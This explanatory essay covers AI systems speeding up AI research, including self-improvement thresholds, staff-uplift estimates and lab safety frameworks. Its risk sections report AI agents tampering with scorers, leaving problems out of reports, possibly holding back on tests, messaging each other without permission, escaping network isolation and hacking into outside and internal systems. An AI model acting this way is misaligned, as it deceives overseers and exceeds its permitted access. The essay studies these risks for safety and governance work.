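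### The limit set by the work people keep

If people do a share h of the work at their old pace, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole project goes

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose directing the research is 10% of the work. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project goes 5.3 times faster, and if AI makes everything else 100 times faster, it goes 9.2 times faster. Even if the rest took no time at all, the project could go only ten times faster.

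Once execution is 100 times faster, direction takes up 92% of the project's time. Better coding agents would then barely speed up the project, while halving the time people spend on decisions would almost double its speed. So a laboratory that has automated execution has a growing incentive to hand direction to AI systems too, even if it isn't sure they have good taste.

The limit rises from 10 to 20 if AI systems summarise results so well that people decide twice as fast, and it falls if faster experiments produce more results that need interpreting. Anthropic expects that if AI systems build their own successors, the pace will depend entirely on compute and on how quickly those systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

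### Experiments still need compute

A laboratory whose researchers suddenly worked ten times faster would soon run short of GPUs. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a rough formula for this, in which the speed of research on algorithms is proportional to

(speed of labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

If labour becomes ten times faster and compute stays fixed, this research goes about 3.5 times faster. The essay also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect, so overall progress goes about 2.7 times faster.

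The same formula can compare the two routes. The table assumes that AI makes execution 30 times faster, which is about the largest speedup for which the formula is reliable, according to the essay. In the first column, people still do 10% of the work at their old pace. In the second, AI does that part 30 times faster as well.

| How many times faster | People direct | AI directs |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 7.7 | 30 |
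| Research on algorithms | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| Overall AI progress | 2.4 | 4.7 |

AI direction makes labour almost four times faster here, but overall progress only twice as fast, because the experiments still have to run.

This assumes that the AI system chooses experiments as well as people do. If it chose worse ones, by this formula it could waste about 80% of the compute before AI-directed research became as slow as human-directed research. The 80% figure accounts only for wasted experiments, though. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers also drew wrong conclusions, which extra speed would not fix.

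Redwood Research is unsure of the exponents. It considers a labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, so ten times the labour speed could make research on algorithms two to five times faster. There could also be a hard limit on the speedup if researchers can do very little without more compute.

### When progress sustains itself

Research that becomes several times faster does not necessarily keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what continued acceleration would require. It defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. Automating all research would not guarantee this, because a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each discovery made the next one harder to find. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion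 therefore does not automatically follow from machines that can design machines.

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a training recipe needs half the compute to reach the same capability. Greater efficiency produces more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which raises efficiency again. Research effort is a single index that combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

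| Quantity | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort | About 1 |
| Effect of capability on research | Proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Uncertain |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | ECI points gained each time efficiency rises 2.7-fold (one unit of natural logarithm) | About 6.5 |

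Efficiency, staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. This means laboratories have had to double their research effort with every doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady.

The 6.5 comes from how models' ECI scores rise with training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency raises the score as much as doubling compute, so either one adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

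The middle quantity must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.154 per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive. A doubling of efficiency would add 4.5 points, which at this threshold would double research effort, just enough to keep the next doubling on schedule. Above the threshold, the next doubling would come sooner.

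To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no uplift at the start of that period and a fourfold one at the end, based on a survey of Anthropic's staff. That gives ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 0.09 per point. At this rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and progress would slow unless the lab added people or chips.

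### How firm is the estimate?

The 0.09 is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and the uplift applies only to people's work, which is one part of research effort. With Redwood Research's exponent, four times the labour gives 2.1 times the research effort, which lowers the 0.09 to about 0.05 per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If researchers were only 1.2 times as productive halfway through and four times as productive at the end, the last eight points would have added about 0.15 each, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

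The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 0.07, below their own estimate of 0.09. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. One new measurement could therefore change their conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining.

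Even a loop that passes the threshold might stay above it only briefly. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times as efficient would cut total compute by just under half. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief speedup a "growth spurt", and it resembles the one-time jumps in the apple-picking model.

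The acceleration could also be limited to easily checked work if, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, gains there do not carry over to other work. There is also evidence that some better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might gain less than the model predicts.

However, more capable models also bring in money, which speeds up research by buying more chips and data. The calibration leaves this effect out because it works more slowly.

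### Adding better choices of experiment

In this model, a more capable AI system helps only by making each dollar spent on running AI researchers buy more research. The size of this effect is the share of research spending that goes on running them, multiplied by γ (gamma), which measures how much more useful an AI researcher becomes with each ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, the effect would reach the threshold only if running AI researchers took up more than half of all research spending.

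Jaffe and Sherburn add a second effect. An AI system that chooses better experiments also gets more out of the experimental compute. On TasteVal, which compares models' choices of experiment with those of experts, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. Each point therefore adds ln 2 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.151, to the effective amount of experimental compute. The total gain per point is

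0.151 × (share spent on experiments that AI directs) + γ × (share spent on running AI researchers)

The next table works this out for γ = 0.25 and three invented budgets. The threshold is 0.154.

| Who directs the experiments | People | Experiments | AI researchers | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with no spending on people | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.20 |
| AI, with a third spent on people | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.13 |
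| People | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.08 |

Only the first budget passes. More generally, Jaffe and Sherburn find that if AI directs all the research and no money goes to people, progress sustains itself whenever γ is above about 0.21, for almost any split of spending between experiments and AI researchers. Values above 0.21 make up the upper 60% of the estimated range. If a third of spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

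The case with a third spent on people is closer to how laboratories have worked. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. Another is that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. A laboratory with a budget like that would probably miss the threshold even if AI chose every experiment.

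These results depend on some strong assumptions. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that γ does not already include better choices of experiment, although choosing better experiments is surely part of what makes a researcher more useful. They also assume that choices improve as fast in frontier research as on TasteVal's small, quickly scored tasks.

The 4.6 figure could be anywhere from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. At 8.8, the first budget in the table barely passes. At 15.7, the rate before GPT-5.2, it fails. Some of the change in the rate since then may only reflect how the multiplier behaves near the experts' level.

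### The same trend in the AI Futures Model

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses to estimate when superhuman AI will arrive. In that model, the speed of progress after AI has fully automated coding depends heavily on how fast research taste improves. If taste improves fast enough, the model produces a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of the speed-up from AI come sooner than the last.

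They started from the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, used in August 2026, which imply that taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. They changed this to 4.6 points and ran 10,000 simulations.

| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of artificial superintelligence | Mid-2030 (2030.5) | Late 2028 (2028.9) |
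| Chance that superintelligence arrives before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The extrapolations assume that TasteVal's rate holds in frontier research and will continue throughout the period the model covers, although the rate is based on less than a year of data. They also assume that the rest of Kokotajlo's settings are correct.

The most doubtful assumption is that the unmeasured parts of taste, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the measured parts. There is no comparable trend for the unmeasured parts, and if they improve more slowly, the results in the right-hand column are too high.

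Kokotajlo's figure of about 8 points per doubling is also within TasteVal's margin of error, so the new data do not show that his original setting was wrong. But halving one uncertain number can make the median forecast more than a year and a half earlier.

### What fourfold output would mean

The fourfold uplift in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate comes from a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found the general claim plausible but thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

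Redwood Research objected that nobody outside the company could tell what "four times" meant. It might mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings, or as useful as having four times as many employees, which helps much less. Or it might mean only that employees' current tasks would take four times as long by hand, including some tasks they would never have started without AI.

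On the first meaning, Redwood Research's formula implies that overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, which Redwood found very hard to believe. Redwood guessed that AI helped about as much as making employees work 1.55 times faster, which by the same formula would speed up overall progress by less than a fifth.

Staff surveys were already in doubt. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey in that report gave "little evidence" about the overall risk, because of its size and wording and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In an early 2025 trial, METR had found that software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

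Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid relying on self-reports in a July 2026 note that gave his own opinion. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, his simplest model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result barely changes however easily code can replace other research work, because researchers would shift their time accordingly.

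Kwa's estimate is more sensitive to what counts as code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for this lowers the uplift to about 2. People may also write programs they would not have bothered with before and that add little to the research. Kwa settled on about 2.5, well above Redwood Research's guess but below what the staff said.

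### From "well short" of a doubling to about double

Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In April 2026, it wrote in the system card accompanying its new model, Mythos Preview, that it was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and that the speed-up came mainly from engineering and less from research judgement.

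That finding could be right even if researchers were several times more productive, because progress also depends on compute. Estimates differed on how much productivity uplift would double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Redwood Research's formula implies that employees would need to work about 5.3 times faster. Kwa estimated about 3.5 times, leaving out the effect of larger training runs.

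The April finding is now out of date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. It also quotes METR's November review of Anthropic, which found that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

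METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Taken at face value, that estimate implies that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, just below Anthropic's threshold. A speedup of that size would require an uplift of nearly four by Redwood Research's formula. So the fourfold figure that seemed implausible in April may be about right for the models Anthropic was using by the autumn.

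Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reports that METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic has promised its own analysis, including where it stands in relation to its safety policy.

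There are reasons to be careful with the 1.9 figure. METR notes that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

Faster progress at Anthropic also does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' condition assumes a fixed supply of people and chips, but chip supply has been growing quickly. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by itself would make research about 1.6 times faster every year. People also still directed most of the research during the speed-up.

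The newest staff estimates would suggest a much stronger loop. According to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had doubled between those two models, the condition would hold as long as the newer model scored less than 4.5 ECI points higher. However, METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, and doubling each person's output would not double research effort while experiments still had to wait for compute.

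## What can go wrong when AI systems help build their successors

A laboratory that uses AI to speed up its research comes to depend on a growing amount of work that nobody has fully read. Some of that work shapes the next model, so a fault in the work may carry over to that model. The most worrying fault is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. Mistakes and outside attackers can also do damage.

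Two of the main dangers are that an AI agent could corrupt research that later decisions rely on, and that it could misuse the access its work gives it. OpenAI warned of both in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blog thezvi quotes at length, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Astra was its first public model to reach the company's "High" level for helping to improve AI systems. Anthropic is also concerned about small faults growing as each model helps to build the next.

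### Corrupted research

An AI system can spoil research even when humans direct it. OpenAI's examples are altering evaluation code or results, generating unsuitable training data, putting security holes into research software, and giving researchers a misleading account of an experiment. All of these can look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. They cause harm later if the bad work passes automated checks and human review, researchers build on it, and the next model is less safe than the researchers believe.

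Suppose a laboratory will release a model only if it behaves dangerously in fewer than 1% of 1,000 test cases. The model does so in 20 cases, or 2%, but an agent cleaning the results discards 12 of those 20 because their logs look like crashed runs. That leaves 8 failures in 988 cases, about 0.8%, and the model passes. The agent may have acted in good faith, since dangerous behaviour can look like a malfunction.

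Agents have already given distorted accounts of their work, which is the first step in this chain. GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI is still investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Agents have also interfered with scoring. Some cheated in the weak-to-strong experiment, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents at OpenAI had worked together on ways to fool or tamper with an automated scorer.

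The later links are inferences, because none of these findings shows a distorted result getting past review, influencing a training decision and making a later model worse. Outsiders would also struggle to trace a fault in a finished model back to an agent's work because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, laboratories do not systematically report how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

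Distorted evaluations are especially harmful because laboratories use evaluations to decide how much to trust a model. A model can distort the results itself if it recognises a test and changes its behaviour, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. It did slightly worse on one set of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model held back because it sensed a test. The two sets of tests may instead have measured different things, and another outside group found both gains and losses. If the model did hold back, OpenAI's tests understate what it can do, but a laboratory cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

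Human direction reduces this danger but does not remove it. Even people who choose every experiment rely on the last table an agent gave them, so it is safer for them to check the raw results too.

When an AI system chooses which experiments to run, it can leave out the one that would expose a fault, either on purpose or because it never thought of it. Reviewers would then have to notice that an experiment is missing, which is harder than catching a false number.

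### Misused access

Research agents need access to much of what a laboratory most wants to protect. Sarma and colleagues describe this as insider-level access to code, data and models, and warn that someone who compromised an internal research agent could subtly influence future AI systems. Even a well-behaved model can therefore be dangerous if the wrong person controls it. OpenAI's threat model also covers what a model might do on its own, such as obtaining model weights or the passwords and keys that open other systems.

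In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, pool what they had learned and get online, although OpenAI meant them to work separately and without the internet. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than a public model would have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release.

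The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and then turned to OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers that OpenAI used to run virtual machines. OpenAI discovered the activity through a security alert that day and began stopping the tests. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

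The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. Their further intrusions did not raise their scores.

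Research agents also often have to choose between reporting failure and cheating, because many research problems cannot be solved within the budget. An agent told to speed up a training recipe that is already close to its limit may face this choice. In the shadow evaluations, where agents wrote two papers that reviewers rejected, the agents had no way to report failure.

The incident also involved extremely large amounts of reasoning, and some agents took greater risks as they reasoned more. On TasteVal, more reasoning led to better choices of experiment, so the setting that makes a model a better researcher might also make it more dangerous when it gets stuck. The evidence for this is weak because agents with impossible tasks tend to reason for longer, so the extra reasoning may have been a result of the difficulty and not the cause of the risk-taking.

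Agents have got around their restrictions, collected credentials and taken control of research machines, but OpenAI's account does not describe them using that control to change how a later model was trained. Sourbut (2026) similarly says in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have already broken into and out of computer systems, but that a full escape, or infiltration by an AI insider, is still hypothetical.

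Two months later, on 20 September, another OpenAI research model got past network isolation during training and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

Human direction does little to reduce this danger. People had set the tasks in July, and the agents had no authority over OpenAI's research. An agent that only carries out instructions still needs access to the code and the machines. Limiting each agent's access would help more. The agent in the duplicate-filter project, for example, needs some web pages and a few GPUs, but not the weights of the company's best model.

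Such limits are harder to keep if AI systems direct the research. A system that chooses projects and allocates compute needs access to many teams' records, and it may need permission to start large training runs. IT之家 also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that risk rises once employees let a model use Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. An AI system directing research would need most of this access to be of much use.

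### Faults that grow from one model to the next

Anthropic's June essay describes a future in which today's rare cases of misalignment compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control of the models.

Suppose a model occasionally cheats, and its developers ask it to write the graders used to train its successor. The graders may miss the kinds of cheating the model does. Training then rewards the successor for cheating, so it cheats a little more often, and it then writes the graders for the next model.

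Whether the fault grows depends on how much of it the developers catch. In the next table, each model would have three times as many faults as the last if nobody checked, and the first model makes 1 fault in every 10,000 actions. (The numbers are invented.)

| Share of faults caught in each generation | Change per generation | Faults per 10,000 actions after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times | 58 |
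| 60% | 1.2 times | 6.2 |
| 70% | 0.9 times | 0.35 |

The fault dies out if developers catch more than two-thirds of it in each generation. But they may catch less of it as models become harder to check. Suppose they catch 70% in the first generation and five percentage points less in each later generation. The rate falls slightly to 0.95 per 10,000 after two generations and is still only 1.1 after three, which would reassure almost anyone. By the tenth it is 63, higher than anything in the table. Anthropic raises a similar worry, that people may not build the tools needed to tell which trend they are on.

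People would catch many faults. For example, if a filter removes most of the computer code from the training data, the finished model programs badly and somebody notices. Faults are more likely to last if they raise the scores people watch, or at least don't lower them. Cheating is one example, because it can raise a model's scores.

OpenAI has seen faults grow during the development of a single model. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the July research model. Training reinforced the cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in its cybersecurity tests. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI believes this began as a side effect of training agents to work together, which is useful when people ask for it.

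Faults can also spread between agents without further training. The July agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent recognised that it should not be attacking an outside company and paused, but another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. A laboratory that runs its agents as a research team, with some managing others, could have the same problem.

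OpenAI's evidence concerns the training of one model, so it is still an inference that a model would pass a fault to a successor it helped build. The evidence also doesn't show that faults would multiply at a steady rate, as they do in the table.

Human direction reduces this danger if people examine what goes into each new model, because they then have a chance to stop the fault at every generation. But OpenAI's model learned to cheat even though people set the laboratory's priorities and nobody had decided to reward cheating. With AI direction, the faulty model might also decide what to measure, and it would be less likely to look for something it did not recognise as a fault.

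### People lose track of the system

As agents do more of the work on a model, people read less of that work and can lose their understanding of the model, even if no agent misbehaves. They can ask an AI system to explain what they missed, but they may no longer know enough to tell whether the explanation is right.

Comments that Anthropic has published from its staff suggest the first part of this is happening. In May 2026, one employee had not written any code for about five months. Another missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. Claude is faster, but the favours had created some "mutual awareness" among them. OpenAI may be losing some of this too, since fewer of its researchers now go to office hours for help with broken experiments. This evidence is only a few comments and one attendance trend, and researchers who spend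 less time on scripts could spend more time understanding results.

The July incident was worse because knowledge of the problem was scattered within OpenAI. One team had noticed an agent using the message board and getting online without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not realise how important that was. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave messages. This was partly an ordinary failure of communication between people, but such failures do more harm when agents can act on a weakness within hours.

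Models are also becoming harder to understand. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that it gets harder to know exactly what models can do as they become more capable. OpenAI has also found that its newest model is harder to monitor than its predecessor in some tests. It is still an inference that people will eventually understand models too little to find or repair a serious fault.

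Human direction slows people's loss of understanding only if they stay close to the experiments, and AI direction is likely to speed it up. In both cases, poor understanding makes the other dangers worse because people catch a smaller share of faults.

### Capability moves ahead of safety work

AI systems may speed up work on capability more than work on safety. Developers can often measure whether a model writes faster code, but they have more difficulty measuring whether it will behave well in situations nobody has tested. If agents are most useful where answers are easy to check, as sceptics of AI-directed research argue, much safety work will benefit less.

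Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory finishes a new model every six months and needs four months to test it and fix the problems. AI then makes capability research three times as fast and safety work one and a half times as fast. A new model now arrives every two months, but its safety work takes about 2.7 months. After a year, a single safety team that takes the models in order has received six and finished four. The laboratory can hire another team, hold models back, or release them with weaker evidence that they are safe.

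GPT-6.2 Astra provides some evidence of such a gap. On a test that used recently disclosed browser flaws, it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched less than three months earlier. It did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but in early testing it was worse at resisting attempts to get around its rules. OpenAI responded by adjusting which requests the model refuses.

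Thezvi argues that a flat alignment score means OpenAI is falling behind, because alignment gets harder as models improve and the tests become more misleading. That seems reasonable, but it's hard to say how far behind OpenAI is. The scores have no common scale, and tests by the security firm Irregular showed no improvement in the new model's hacking ability.

Pachocki has said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on restricting what models can access. OpenAI has also held back a model to give safety work more time. A laboratory can therefore let safety work catch up if it accepts the delay, and the claim that safety work will keep falling behind is an inference.

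Human direction reduces this danger only if people use it to move staff and compute to safety work, or to slow down. Anthropic's research sped up a great deal while people still directed most of it. An AI director could make the imbalance worse if it favored projects with quick, clear scores, since capability research has more such projects.

### Giving the safety work to AI systems

If safety work falls behind because people are slow, laboratories could give more of it to AI systems. Anthropic suggests that models with good research taste might find safety methods that people have not thought of, if the models are well aligned. It adds that such models might be wise enough to stop development if they could not find such methods.

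Laboratories already use AI for some of this work, as Anthropic did in its weak-to-strong experiment. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its own containment by trying to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents they should be isolated from. The company also used automated monitors to search the July agents' records for misbehaviour.

Attacking containment is a good task for AI systems because success is easy to confirm. If an agent gets online, it has found a real weakness, whatever its motives. A report of no weaknesses is much less reassuring, because the agents may not have been good enough, or a misaligned agent may have found a weakness and hidden it. A laboratory can therefore use an agent it does not trust to find problems, but it needs to trust the agent much more before believing that there are none.

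Repairs fall somewhere in between. Suppose an agent proposes a training change that stops a model from lying about its mistakes. People can test the change on new questions, but they may miss that the model now lies only about mistakes it predicts nobody will check. The agent could have caused this without planning to deceive anyone. Most of the misalignment described here involved agents chasing a score, and an agent that did the same in safety research would produce repairs that score well but leave the fault in place. I think this is a more immediate problem than a model that secretly tries to make its successor dangerous, because laboratories have already seen agents cheat in this way.

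A second AI system could check the work, but this helps less if the two share blind spots. As an invented example, suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad repairs. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad repairs will get past both. But if the reviewers are copies of the same model, and half of the repairs each one misses are of a kind that no copy can recognise, a little over 5% will get past both, and adding more copies cannot bring this below 5%. Reviewers from different developers may share fewer blind spots, but a laboratory would have to show its most sensitive work to a competitor's model.

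An older model that people have studied for longer could also review a newer model's work. This avoids relying on the newer model to judge itself, but the older model may not understand the most sophisticated work, where a hidden fault would matter most. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment addressed a version of this problem. Until someone solves it, people will have to check the most important results themselves, which limits how far AI systems can close the gap between capability and safety.

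Faults with known causes would be a useful test of AI agents that do safety research. A laboratory could train a fault into a small model, ask the agents to remove it, and judge the repair with tests the agents never see. Giving human researchers the same job and budget would show whether the agents were any better. But the results would be weak evidence about an agent that works honestly only when it suspects a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra already shows more signs of recognising tests than the model before it.

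## How laboratories and governments respond to AI systems that improve AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a written policy that describes dangerous levels of ability and what the company will do when a model reaches one. All three treat the ability to do AI research as a separate danger, alongside abilities such as hacking. OpenAI published the first version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, well before its models came near these levels. The companies write these policies themselves, judge their own models against them and can change them.

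### Levels of research ability

In 2025, each company's policy had two levels for AI research.

| Company | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": helps as much as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
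| Anthropic (2025) | Fully automates the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Dramatically speeds up the rate at which models improve |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Has made AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024 | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

At the High level, OpenAI's policy requires stronger security, mainly to stop anyone stealing the model. At the Critical level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's lower level called for tighter security and a written argument about the risk that the model pursues aims of its own. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security at each level, and reviews the safety argument before it releases such a model or uses it widely inside the company.

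A model can reach OpenAI's High level without directing any research, because an engineer's assistant works on problems that others chose. Anthropic's benchmark is an entry-level researcher, who also works mostly on problems chosen by others. Google DeepMind's higher level is more demanding because its benchmark is a research team, which normally chooses its own approach and often its own problems.

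The levels based on pace depend on AI's effect on progress, so a company can cross one while people still make all the decisions. A company that measures pace doesn't have to test research taste, but it gets a late warning, because it needs months of faster progress to be sure of the change and will have built more capable models by then.

The companies also disagree about how much acceleration is dangerous. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, which would be close to a twofold threshold but far below OpenAI's fivefold one. This comparison is rough because the policies measure from different starting periods.

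### The rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a model it was releasing to the public. It judged that the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. Just over four months earlier, in July, none of the three GPT-5.6 models had reached High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

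Thezvi reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests. The last column compares them with the decisions a research director has to make.

| Test | The model's task | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs | What caused a failure that OpenAI can already explain |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output | Which programming techniques to try |
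| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy | Which changes to the training recipe to test |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a given task, with limited time and compute | Which data and training method to use |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model from competition data that predicts held-out examples well | Which method to use and how to refine it |

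The debugging test comes closest to measuring how well a model interprets results, which is part of directing research. A model that blames a crash on the wrong piece of code would misdirect the next experiment. But the test starts from an experiment that OpenAI already knows has failed. The problem in the duplicate-filter project was harder to notice, because the runs finished normally and the loss improved while the filter was removing computer code. The debugging test also doesn't measure whether a model can judge if the failed experiment is worth repairing.

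The last three tests involve more choice. A model that cuts the training time of a small network has to decide which experiment to run next, and it may have to abandon an approach that has stopped working. These decisions are direction at the two narrower levels. In all five tests, though, OpenAI chooses the problem and the measure of success. A model could do very well on them and still write papers like the two that reviewers rejected in the shadow evaluations.

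The tests therefore suit the High level fairly well, since it describes an engineer's assistant. They are much less suited to detecting the superhuman research scientist in OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI would need tests for this in which the model picks the problem or has to decide for itself what counts as an answer.

Thezvi calls the improvement on the NanoGPT test a huge jump and a sign of how quickly AI can go from not very helpful to very helpful at a task. Some scores also fell, and thezvi would like OpenAI to be more curious about why. Overall, thezvi thinks the five tests are good enough if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally. That seems right for the rating itself, although outsiders cannot check that experience.

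Public contests give some idea of how fast models are improving at this kind of work. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on a version of the speedrun scored by training steps, where fewer is better. After 24 hours, GPT-5.5 had reached 3,234 steps and Claude Fable 5 3,010. Fable 5 continued for more than eight days and reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record.

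These percentages imply a human record of about 2,600 steps. In Prime Intellect's earlier contest, agents beat the human record with 2,930 steps. If the rules are the same, people have since improved well beyond that, perhaps with help from AI. Agents have improved a lot at this task, but people may still be finding ideas that agents miss.

### Why a cheaper model can matter as much

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol scores within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. Thezvi notes that the two are also very close on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, though other tests show a larger gap.

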